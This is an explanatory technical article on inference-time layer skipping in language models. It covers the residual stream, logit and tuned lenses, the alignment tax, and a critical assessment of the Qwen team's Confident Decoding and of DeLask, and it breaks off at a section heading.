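# Inference-time layer skipping to recover capabilities lost through alignment in language models

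## How a model turns layers into tokens, and what alignment training can cost

Inference-time layer skipping is a family of techniques that change how a trained language model uses its last layers while it generates text, without changing the model's weights. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and normally predicts the next word from the output of the top one. Some researchers now doubt that the top layer is always the best choice. They suspect that the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant may teach the last layers to shift good intermediate predictions towards generic or preferred wording, hiding skill that the lower layers still have. The Qwen team's Confident Decoding, introduced in *Deeper is Not Always Better* (2026), tries to avoid this by taking each token from a more confident layer near the top. Evaluating such a method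 requires some understanding of what a layer computes and what capabilities a model can lose in assistant training.

### The residual stream and the output head

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which people first tried many of these ideas, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version turns each input token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and sends that vector through 48 layers, also called blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on the one vector alone. A block does not replace the vector. It adds an update to it:

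h(j+1) = h(j) + Block_j(h(j))

Here h(j) is the vector for one token as it enters block j, and the second term is what the block computes from it. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, the vector h(L) goes to the output head, which normalises it and then applies a linear map to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A decoding rule uses the probabilities to pick a token, which is added to the text before the model runs again for the next position.

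Since every block only adds, the final vector equals any earlier vector plus all the updates that came after it:

h(L) = h(j) + Block_j(h(j)) + … + Block_L−1(h(L−1))

An intermediate vector h(j) has the same length as h(L), so the output head can take it as input. Setting the later updates to zero and applying the head to h(j) gives a complete next-token distribution, called the layer readout. One forward pass therefore yields one candidate prediction per layer.

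### What a readout shows, and how it misleads

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*, and called the technique the logit lens. The earliest layers gave nonsense, or crude guesses with the right part of speech. A decent guess usually appeared in the middle layers, and the later layers refined it. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for instance, the top guess was first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". In another test, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers, so reading out the token slightly early would have given a different word.

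The output head need not work on intermediate layers. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while rotating the vector at every layer, and the output head would then give meaningful results only at the final layer. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why training tends not to produce such a network. First, blocks add to the stream, so the old coordinates carry through unless something pushes a block to change them. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favors many small changes over one big change. Ten steps of size 0.1 add a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while a single step of size 1 adds a penalty of 1. Both are only tendencies, so training could still produce such a network.

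*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens gave nothing interpretable on GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token itself, not a plausible continuation. Even a readout that looks sensible can systematically favour certain words. To measure this bias, the paper averaged each layer's readouts over a large body of text and compared the result with the final layer's average, using KL divergence, a measure in bits of how far one distribution is from another. Most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B were 4 to 5 bits off, while the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B were only 0.0068 bits apart on the same measure.

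Belrose and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The later updates do not average out to zero, so dropping them removes a constant that the output head may rely on. The coordinates also drift with depth. A few dimensions with very high variance are spread unevenly over the layers, and the statistics often shift sharply at the last layer. Their solution, the tuned lens, gives each layer a small learned "translator", made up of a matrix A_j and an offset b_j, and applies the output head to A_j h(j) + b_j instead of the raw h(j). Training adjusts only the translators, to bring each layer's readout as close as possible to the final layer's distribution. This greatly reduced the bias, and the readouts predicted text much better in every model family the team tested.

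That training target matters for layer skipping because, if the last layers do spoil some predictions, a translator trained to imitate the final layer will learn to reproduce the spoiled predictions. The raw readout avoids this problem, but it uses an output head that was never trained to read intermediate vectors, so what looks like a different prediction at layer 30 may be a misreading. Neither method reliably shows what the middle layers would have answered.

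In the same paper, the researchers also applied translators from LLaMA 13B, without further training, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers had built from LLaMA. On a corpus of assistant conversations, these translators did as well as ones the team had trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, they did worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. So in this case the mapping from the middle layers to the output had barely changed, which is in mild tension with the idea that assistant training rewrites the last layers. However, this is only one model, and an average over all tokens could hide damage at the few tokens where a chain of reasoning changes direction.

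### Entropy

A method that chooses between layers needs a measure of each readout's uncertainty, usually Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. If a readout over a toy vocabulary of four tokens gives probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first token contributes 0.97 × 0.044 ≈ 0.04 bits and the others 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.07 bits each, for a total of about 0.24 bits. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy rises to 1.36 bits. Four equal probabilities give the maximum, 2 bits. *ConfLayers* (2026), a method for speeding up generation, converts entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1, so the three cases score 0.88, 0.32 and 0.

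Low entropy means that a small number of candidates dominate, as *SeLaR* (2026) puts it, while high entropy means that probability is spread across several. Entropy does not measure correctness. If the token with probability 0.97 is wrong, the entropy is still 0.24 bits, and a misread layer that only echoes the input token can also have very low entropy.

### The kinds of post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text, mostly from the internet. Everything after that is post-training, and it comes in several kinds.

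In supervised tuning, people write good answers to prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. The standard example is InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the supervised model. Labelers rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm (here, PPO) then shifts the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty limits how far the model moves from a reference model, usually its own starting point.

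Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and gives each answer y a score, r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The score measures how much more probable y is under the model being trained, π, than under a frozen reference copy, π_ref, and the constant β sets its scale. The loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, so it falls as the gap between the two scores widens. This can happen even if the chosen answer does not become more probable. The experiments in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added a supervised term to keep the chosen answers' probabilities steady, and at least 96% of the gap came from making rejected answers less probable.

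These three make up alignment training. Reasoning RL rewards correct results rather than preferred wording. In the setup of *Agentic-OPD* (2026), for example, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The same paper also cites earlier work on mathematical reasoning in which models lost abilities they had shown partway through training, under both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, with forgetting scores between 6.4% and 56.1%. Many current assistants have gone through both alignment training and reasoning RL, so preference training is not necessarily the reason a finished model lacks a skill.

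### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses, or stops showing, because of alignment training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it as the reference model's average score on general benchmarks unrelated to the preference data, minus the aligned model's average on the same benchmarks. A positive difference indicates a loss.

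InstructGPT is the historical example of a model losing capabilities through alignment training. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public benchmarks, including DROP (questions about a paragraph that require counting or arithmetic), SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) and translation from French. The table gives their results for the 175-billion-parameter models, where higher scores are better. Zero-shot prompts contain only the task, while few-shot prompts also contain some worked examples.

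| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
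| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows results for the released recipe, a training method that recovered much of the lost performance. Even without it, performance did not fall on every task. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, RLHF raised zero-shot accuracy from 56% to 70%.

This unevenness is a reason to distrust a single average. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* found the same pattern with DPO. A routing task whose format was furthest from the verbose style in the preference data suffered most, and an information-extraction task held up best. In total, pairs that taught style also pushed down rejected answers more than pairs that taught correctness, by a factor of 3.65 or 1.36 depending on the numerical precision. This fits the suspicion that preferences about wording cause the harm, although the paper makes no causal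 claim. The algorithm also seems to matter. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports a smaller tax from DPO than from other preference methods. It also cites a 2021 study by Askell and colleagues that found no significant tax when a prompt alone made the model behave like an assistant.

### Suppressed or erased

A lower score may mean either that the weights no longer support the skill, or that they still do but the model's ordinary output fails to show it. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first catastrophic forgetting and reserves "alignment tax" for the second. Most of the experimental papers use "tax" for both, which is understandable, since a benchmark score can't be used to distinguish them.

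Models do suppress content that they can produce. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examined 300 ordinary answers from three models and found no solutions that work by something other than cause and effect. All three models produced such solutions when the prompt explicitly asked for them. The paper considers alignment training a likely cause but did not compare a base model with an aligned one. Avoiding a type of content is also different from getting a maths problem wrong.

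Roitman lists four checks for deciding which kind of loss one has:

- Run the base model on the failing task. If it succeeds where the tuned model fails completely, he diagnoses erasure.
- Prompt the tuned model more carefully. If that brings the skill back, the skill was only suppressed.
- Put a few worked examples in the prompt. Recovery again points to suppression, and failure even with many examples points to erasure.
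- Measure perplexity, the model's average surprise at each next token, on text like that used in pretraining. A spike suggests erasure, a stable value suppression.

The book gives no experiments to support these rules of thumb, and some are better than others. The first seems weak because a base model's success shows that there was a skill to lose, but the base model would also succeed if the skill had only been suppressed. The perplexity check is also flawed, since a model that has learned to write like an assistant may predict web text worse without having forgotten any arithmetic. Prompting and worked examples are better evidence, at least when they succeed. If they fail, the reason may be that nobody found the right prompt.

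The InstructGPT table allows a rough version of the third check. Each model should be compared with GPT-3 under the same kind of prompt, since examples help GPT-3 too. On DROP, the supervised model scores almost 12 points below GPT-3 without examples but no lower with them, so that loss looks like suppression. Part of it may be due to format, because F1 measures overlap with a short reference answer. A chatty reply scores badly, and examples show the model how brief to be. The results for RLHF without the pretraining mix are harder to interpret. With examples, its gap to GPT-3 shrinks from about 14 points to 7.5 on DROP, but only from about 15 to 13 on translation. Either some of that ability was lost, or a handful of examples wasn't enough to bring it out.

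A method that leaves the weights unchanged can recover a capability only if it was suppressed rather than erased. If no layer computes the right answer any more, no choice of layer will find it. Even a suppressed capability may not be recoverable by skipping layers. For example, a better prompt can restore a skill by changing what happens in the third layer, in which case the last layers were not the obstacle. Layer skipping helps only when an intermediate layer produces a good prediction, in a form that the output head or the remaining layers can use, and later layers spoil it.

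Researchers have tried three ways to extract such a prediction. Earlier-layer decoding runs every layer but takes the token from the readout of a layer before the last. Block skipping omits or scales down a layer's update during the forward pass, which changes the vector that later layers receive. Mixing methods combine the readouts of several layers into one distribution and pick the token from that.

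## Confident Decoding: taking the token from a more confident near-final layer

Confident Decoding is a form of earlier-layer decoding that needs no training. At every step, the decoder compares the readouts of the last few layers and takes the token from a layer that is more confident than its neighbours. Xuanming Zhang and ten co-authors, working with Alibaba's Qwen team, published the method on 20 June 2026 in *Deeper is Not Always Better*.

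### Guess, refine, perturb

The method is based on a pattern the researchers call Guess-Refine-Perturb. According to them, early layers form coarse guesses, and intermediate layers refine the meaning that the reasoning depends on. The final layers can then push the refined prediction towards tokens that are generic or that alignment training favoured. They claim that this last phase does harm only some of the time, which is why the method searches for a layer to use instead of always dropping the last few.

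In their summary on Hugging Face, the researchers attribute the perturbation to alignment training such as RLHF or DPO, which they think adds "low-rank steering perturbations" to the final layers. "Low-rank" means that the changes lie along a few directions in the residual stream, whatever the text is about. In the extreme case, a late layer adds some multiple of the same vector at every position. The output head then raises the scores of one fixed group of tokens and lowers the scores of another. This might make a blunt chat reply more polite, but in the middle of a proof it could rank a filler word above the correct symbol.

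The team describes its evidence for the three phases as an information-theoretic analysis of residual streams, a term that covers measurements such as the entropy of each layer's readout. An older study, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), shows in more detail how to measure the first two phases. It examined GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B and arrived at a similar account, called "Guess-then-Refine", which lacks the third phase. Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages at random points, had each model predict the next token, and recorded the top token at every layer. They then grouped these tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, but they accounted for more than 75% of the top predictions at Pythia's first layer and 33% at its last. Gupta and colleagues explain this by a lack of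 context: when a layer has little information about the passage, a common token is the best guess.

The decision flip rate measures refinement by how often the top token at a given layer differs from the model's final prediction. At Pythia's first layer, the rate was about 80% when the top token was one of the ten most common tokens, and almost 100% when it was outside the thousand most common. The rate falls in later layers.

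The results were clearer on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The letters A to D reached the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the remaining layers determined which one the model gave. Gupta and colleagues checked this without using a readout. They took the vector that Pythia had computed at some layer for a sentiment question, where the valid answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was working on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later ones.

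The absence of a perturbation phase in the study is only weak evidence against the Qwen team's claim, because the study's next-token tests used base models, which have had no alignment training that could cause damage. The study also relied on the tuned lens, which imitates the final layer and would therefore hide late damage. But some of the results do show a risk in reading out too early. On the sentiment task, Pythia's readouts favoured "positive" on average until the last layer, which suggests that an earlier readout would get many negative reviews wrong. When the answer to a factual question was several tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the rest. The tokens that most affect the rest of an answer may therefore also be the ones that the model settles in the latest layers.

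The Qwen team suspects that the final layers pull predictions towards very frequent filler words, but Gupta and colleagues found that very frequent words also dominate predictions from the early layers. A decoder meant to avoid generic text therefore can't simply take its token from the earliest layer possible.

How far back Confident Decoding can go depends on the model. *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (2026) reports how often the top token at each layer matched the final choice in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. The researchers applied the output head after every layer at the end of the prompt for each of 5,000 decision items. The top token matched 78% of the time after layer 35, 61% after layer 34, 63% after layer 33, 32% after layer 32, and 13% after layer 31. Up to layer 23, there was almost no agreement.

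These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. The 22% of items on which layer 35 disagrees with the final layer could include good predictions that layer 36 makes worse, unfinished predictions that it corrects, and vectors that the output head decodes incorrectly. The figures still show why a search should stay near the final layer. A decoder that always read this model five layers early would change seven out of eight of these choices, most likely for the worse.

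### The search

For each new token, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Run the full model and keep the residual-stream vectors after the last few layers. These layers are the candidates.
2. Apply the output head to the vectors and compute the entropy of each readout.
3. Start at the last layer and move back one layer at a time, as long as the entropy keeps falling.
4. When the entropy rises, stop and return to the layer just before the rise.
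5. Choose the token from that layer's readout, append it to the text and continue as usual.

The researchers call the search "conservative" and say that it tracks an "entropy valley" and decodes at the peak of the model's confidence. Steps 3 and 4 are the simplest rule that fits this description. A practical version could add safeguards, such as a limit on the number of layers or a minimum drop in entropy before the search leaves the last layer.

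The following example uses a three-token vocabulary and invented probabilities. Entropies are calculated with natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Layer | A | B | C | Entropy | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | A |
| Second-to-last | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | B |
| Third-to-last | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.00 | B |

Ordinary decoding would pick A if it always took the most probable token. Confident Decoding starts at the final layer, where the entropy is 1.03. One layer earlier, the entropy is 0.80, so the search continues. At the layer before that, it rises to 1.00, so the search stops and the method emits B from the second-to-last layer.

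Suppose a fourth layer, further back, had an entropy of 0.60 and gave token C the highest probability. A search for the lowest entropy anywhere would choose C, but the backward search stops at the rise to 1.00 and never reaches that layer. This conservative approach gives some protection against layers far from the output that appear confident because the output head decodes them incorrectly. However, a small rise in entropy can also stop the search before it reaches a better layer.

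The example doesn't show that B is correct. The numbers could be the same if the last layer were partway through correcting a mistake by switching from B to A, with high confidence in the wrong token followed by lower confidence during the switch. Choosing the more confident layer would then undo the correction. The method treats a loss of confidence in the last layer as damage, and experiments are needed to test whether that is right more often than wrong.

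When entropy keeps falling up to the last layer, the search selects that layer and the method behaves like ordinary decoding. This may well be the normal case. *PruneCD* (2025), a method for making models more factual, describes a final "sharpening stage" that early readouts miss. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the early readouts used by an older method had an average entropy of 11.75, against 1.37 for the full model. If the unit is nats, 11.75 is almost the maximum for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so those readouts were close to random guessing. On average, fewer than one of their top 25 tokens was also in the full model's top 25. An entropy search would not choose such layers, but it is vulnerable to layers that are very confident about the wrong token.

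That older method is *DoLa* (2023), which compares an earlier layer's readout with the last one and uses the difference to adjust the final prediction. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024) already selects a layer by entropy, choosing the lowest-entropy layer for open-ended prompts and the highest-entropy layer for all others. Like DoLa, it uses the selected layer only for contrast with the final layer, whereas Confident Decoding emits the selected layer's token directly.

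Code written to reproduce the entropy comparison can normalise the last layer twice by mistake. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) points out that common implementations return the last layer's vector after the final normalisation but the other layers' vectors before it, so code that treats all layers alike will normalise the last one again. An earlier version of the paper contained this mistake. Many current models normalise by dividing a vector by its overall size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. Normalising twice applies each gain twice, so a coordinate with a gain of 2 counts four times as much as one with a gain of 1, instead of twice as much. This distorts only the last layer, where the backward search begins. A replication with this bug could find entropy valleys that aren't there, or miss real ones.

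### Why the forward pass stays the same, and what the readouts cost

"Early exit" often refers to methods that save time by not running the remaining layers. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) studies a typical rule, which accepts an intermediate readout's best token and skips the rest of the model if that token's probability is above some threshold. This causes a problem with the KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values that later tokens need at every layer. If the model stops after layer 30 of 36 for one token, that token has no keys and values at layers 31 to 36. If the next token runs through all 36 layers, the system needs a substitute for the missing keys and values.

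Confident Decoding avoids the problem because it runs every layer at every position, and every layer writes its keys and values to the cache. The decoder chooses which readout to use only after all the layers have run. In the example above, it picks B instead of A, and B becomes the next input token, just as if ordinary decoding had picked it or a user had typed it. For any given text, the cache therefore contains the same values as in a normal run.

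The method can influence later computation only through the text it generates. If a single changed token turns a plus into a minus or starts a different line of proof, everything after it may change too. Counting the changed tokens is therefore not enough to judge the method, because a few changes at critical points could raise accuracy a lot or ruin a long solution.

The method runs every layer and adds work, mainly for the extra readouts, so it cannot make generation faster. The team reports a latency increase of less than 2% and no memory overhead. According to the summary, the method runs inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models to many users.

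The latency figure is lower than one might expect from the arithmetic that extra readouts require. In the largest GPT-2, the output head has 1,600 × 50,257 ≈ 80 million weights, and each of the 48 blocks has about 12 × 1,600² ≈ 31 million. One readout therefore takes about as much arithmetic as 2.6 blocks, or about 5% of a forward pass. Even a search that looks only at the second-to-last layer needs one extra readout per token, and the example above needs two.

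But when a model generates one token at a time for a few users, the processor usually spends most of its time loading weights from memory, not doing arithmetic. If the decoder collects the vectors of all candidate layers and multiplies them by the output head together, it loads the head's 80 million weights only once, as ordinary decoding already does. An overhead below 2% is plausible under these conditions. It should grow when a server handles so many users at once that arithmetic becomes the limit. It may also be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, so the output head makes up a larger share of the total work.

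The memory claim is easier to accept. The decoder holds a few extra vectors and lists of token scores for the current position, which it can discard once it has chosen a token. The KV cache still grows with the length of the text, but the method adds nothing to it.

### The optimal-stopping argument

The researchers also give a theoretical argument for their search rule. They treat the choice of a layer as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone sees options one at a time and has to decide when to stop. A person selling a house, for example, must weigh each offer against the chance of a better one. In Confident Decoding, the options are layers, and the search runs backwards from the last one. Stopping too soon keeps the perturbation, but going too far throws away useful refinement.

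The ideal layer would be the one where refinement is complete and perturbation has not yet set in. *Deeper is Not Always Better* calls this the oracle refinement layer, because the decoder lacks the knowledge to identify it with certainty. The paper claims that the search rule filters out the perturbation and that its loss compared with the oracle is bounded. Both claims assume that projection noise is bounded and that the perturbation from alignment is the dominant effect in the late layers.

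Projection noise is the error from applying the output head to a vector it was not trained on. In the worked example, the last layer's entropy of 1.03 has no such noise, because the output head was trained on that layer. The second-to-last layer's value of 0.80 could be off, but as long as the error is below 0.23 nats, that layer is still the more confident of the two and moving back to it is correct. The decision to stop there is less reliable, because it compares 0.80 with 1.00 and both values contain noise. An error of 0.1 nats in each, in opposite directions, is enough to close the gap.

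A bound on the noise is useful only if it is small compared with such gaps. This is hard to verify because neither the raw readout nor the tuned lens can show what an intermediate vector "really" predicts. Belrose and colleagues found bias in the raw readouts of older models, which is discouraging. Readouts from layers near the end of a current model should be better, and the 78% agreement at layer 35 of Qwen3-8B is consistent with that. However, Belrose and colleagues also saw a sharp shift at the last layer, which would affect even the second-to-last readout.

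*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) compares layers by their vectors, full output distributions and top candidates. It treats similarity between the vectors as necessary for early exit but not sufficient, because a small difference in the vector can change which token ranks first.

The more important assumption is that late perturbation dominates, meaning that when the last layers change a prediction, the effect of alignment outweighs any useful work they do. If this is wrong for some token, using an earlier layer removes a useful correction, as in the case where the last layer was switching from B to A for good reason. The assumption should fail entirely for a base model, which has no alignment training to undo, so the argument gives no reason to expect a benefit there. The theorem assumes that the perturbation exists, so it isn't evidence that aligned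 models have one.

Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only how the selected layer compares with the best layer available, not whether the token is correct.

The approach also assumes that a more confident readout is more likely to be right, since otherwise finding the entropy valley would not help. In aligned models, confidence and correctness may be only weakly linked. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested factual recall on 22,267 queries and found that the base models made most of their errors with low confidence, while post-training moved thousands of errors into a range where the model was almost certain. When the researchers sampled ten answers per question, the aligned models repeated the same invented name in 68.4% of the cases.

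The paper also tested how well semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, separates right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. Semantic entropy is a property of whole answers, so this result does not directly show that token entropy at a near-final layer is useless. But it does suggest that Confident Decoding will probably miss one kind of error. When the last layer is almost certain of a false name, its entropy is already close to zero, so an earlier layer can hardly be more confident and the search will stay at the last layer.

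Researchers also disagree about what a good entropy curve looks like. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes that a base model's answers are more likely to be correct if their entropy drops sharply at a later layer.

### The reported gains

The team tested the method on three families of open models: its own Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They include dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and mixture-of-experts models. Testing models from three developers strengthens the case for the method, because the developers presumably trained their models differently and a quirk of Qwen's training could not explain gains in all three families.

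*Deeper is Not Always Better* reports consistent gains on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields). The team's summary puts numbers on some of the largest:

- 6.5 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond
- 9.4 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark
- 22.4% on Omni-MATH Level 4

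All three are "up to" figures, so they give only the best result on each benchmark. A user can infer little from them about the gain to expect from a randomly chosen model, since a best case of 6.5 points is compatible with an average gain of 1 point or of 5. The summary doesn't include averages, baseline scores or numbers of runs.

GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gain of 6.5 points is about 13 questions. Whether luck could produce that gain depends on how much a model's score varies from run to run. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 60 of the questions as if by coin flip and the rest the same way every time. Two runs with the same decoder would then typically differ by about 5 questions, and the second would beat the first by 13 or more in about one comparison in a hundred. With six models and one comparison each, the chance of at least one such gain is about 7%.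 Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, and even less likely given the paper's report of consistent gains. But the best of several results is usually partly due to luck, and averaging over many runs would show how much.

The Omni-MATH figure is the most striking but also the hardest to interpret, partly because the summary calls the gains on the other two benchmarks "absolute" but doesn't use the word for this one. If the baseline were 40%, an absolute gain of 22.4 points would raise it to 62.4%, while a relative gain of 22.4% would raise it to about 49%.

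It is also unclear what "Level 4" means. *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) collects 4,428 competition problems, rates their difficulty from 0 to 10, and groups the ratings into four tiers. "Level 4" could mean the hardest tier, T4, which covers ratings from 7 to 10, or a rating of 4, which falls in T2 (ratings from 3 to 5). In the paper's tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, the strongest model at the time, solved 63% of the T2 problems and 43% of the T4 problems. Under either reading, Level 4 is only a small part of the benchmark, so results on it are noisier than results on the whole.

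Gao and colleagues also tried a method that needs far more computation to improve answers without retraining the model. They had Qwen2.5-MATH-7b-Instruct generate 256 solutions per problem and used a reward model to choose the best. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 33.2% to 35.8%. For the 72-billion-parameter version, it fell slightly, from 36.2% to 36.0%. These models are old and the comparison is loose, but it makes a gain of 22.4 points for an extra 2% of running time look extraordinary. That is a reason to want the details before relying on the number, and perhaps to suspect that the gain is relative rather than in percentage points.

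Grading could also affect the results. Answers to olympiad problems come in many forms, so Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference solution. They also trained a cheaper grader, Omni-Judge, whose judgments matched GPT-4o's in 91% of cases and human graders' in 86%, and they set aside a subset of problems that fixed rules can grade. If a decoder changes how a model words its final answer, a model-based grader may accept more answers even though the mathematics is no better. Results on the rule-graded subset would be less affected by wording, although fixed rules can misgrade answers in unusual formats.

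Even a real improvement in accuracy may not come from avoiding a late perturbation. Confident Decoding tends to replace a flatter distribution with a sharper one, and lowering the temperature is a much simpler way to concentrate probability on the leading tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the last layer's probabilities in the worked example change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the entropy drops from 1.03 to 0.85 nats. That is almost as low as in the second-to-last layer, but the top token is still A. If the tests used random sampling, part of the gain could come from drawing fewer unlikely tokens rather than from the choice of layer. A baseline with a well-tuned temperature would separate the two effects, as would counting how often the method changes the top token and how often that change leads to a correct solution.

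It would also help to compare the search with a decoder that always uses the second-to-last layer. If that decoder did equally well, the entropy search would be unnecessary. If it did much worse, that would support the team's view that the right layer differs from token to token. A comparison with a decoder that picks randomly among the last few layers would show whether entropy helps choose the layer or whether some variation in the output is enough. None of these comparisons appear in the summary.

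No independent group appears to have replicated the results so far, so the evidence for the size of the gains comes only from the Qwen team, which developed the method. The team links to a public code repository, and the method needs no training, so repeating the tests on an open model should require little more than running the benchmarks.

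## Skipping or blending layers inside the forward pass

Block skipping, unlike Confident Decoding, changes the forward pass itself. If a method leaves out layer j, the next layer receives h(j) instead of h(j) + Block_j(h(j)). Its own update then comes out differently, and so does every update after it. With h′ for the altered vectors, the final vector becomes

h′(L) = h(L) − Block_j(h(j)) + Σ [Block_k(h′(k)) − Block_k(h(k))]

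where the sum runs over all layers k after j. The subtracted term is the update that the method meant to remove. The sum is a side effect: the later layers may make up for the missing update or amplify the disturbance, and the only way to find out is to run the model.

The change can also affect future tokens, because every later layer stores keys and values computed from the altered vector in the KV cache. Skipping a layer can therefore change a word fifty tokens later even if the current word stays the same, which cannot happen under Confident Decoding.

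Skipping layers leaves gaps in the cache, as early exit does. A layer that runs twice needs two sets of entries, so Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, index the cache by position in the execution order. They also compared altered runs that corrected a wrong answer with altered runs that used as much compute but failed on the same problem. The successful runs stayed close to what the full model computes, while the failed ones tended to push the residual stream outside the range that the following layers normally receive. This is a reason to weaken a suspect layer instead of removing it.

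### DeLask

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeLask, a method that skips decoder layers to reduce hallucination (fluent but false statements) rather than the alignment tax. It builds on a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, a transformer's layers act like steps of gradient descent, a procedure that improves a solution in small steps. If one layer moves the prediction in roughly the opposite direction from the layer before, the method treats this as a sign that the prediction has started to get worse.

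For each token, DeLask goes through layers N/2 − 1 to N − 2 of an N-layer model (layers 15 to 30 in a 32-layer model). The vector h(j) is the output of layer j.

1. Apply the output head to h(j) to get the readout p(j).
2. Compute how the layer changed the prediction: Δ(j) = p(j) − p(j−1).
3. Compute the "driftance", the cosine of the angle between this change and the previous one: c(j) = Δ(j)·Δ(j−1) / (‖Δ(j)‖ ‖Δ(j−1)‖). It is 1 if both changes point the same way and −1 if they are exactly opposed.
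4. If c(j) is below a negative threshold τ, treat the layer as harmful. The best value in the paper is τ = −0.15.
5. Blend the harmful layer's output with its input: h(j) ← αh(j) + (1−α)h(j−1), with α = σ(βc(j)), where σ is the logistic function and β a positive constant.

Suppose three successive readouts over a three-token vocabulary are (0.30, 0.40, 0.30), (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.35, 0.45, 0.20). The changes between them are (0.20, −0.10, −0.10) and (−0.15, 0.15, 0). Their cosine is −0.87, which is below −0.15, so DeLask blends. With β = 0.01, α is σ(−0.0087), or about 0.498.

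Since h(j) is h(j−1) plus the layer's update, the blend equals h(j−1) plus α times that update. "Partial skipping" therefore scales down one layer's update, here by half.

The published algorithm takes the vectors from a finished forward pass, modifies some of them up to layer 30 and returns the list. Implemented literally, this would change neither the final vector nor the token. Blending can change the token only if it happens during the pass, before the next layer runs, and the team's code presumably does this.

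DeLask saves no time, because it runs each layer in full before weakening it, and its readouts may well make it slow. Each readout uses the output head, which in LLaMA3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, has about 525 million weights, compared with about 218 million in each layer. Checking layers 15 to 30 takes at least 18 readouts per token, which is more arithmetic than running all 32 layers. Confident Decoding can compute its readouts in one batch at the end, but DeLask has to finish each one before it can determine what to pass on. The paper calls the method lightweight but gives no running times.

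### Why DeLask spares the last layer

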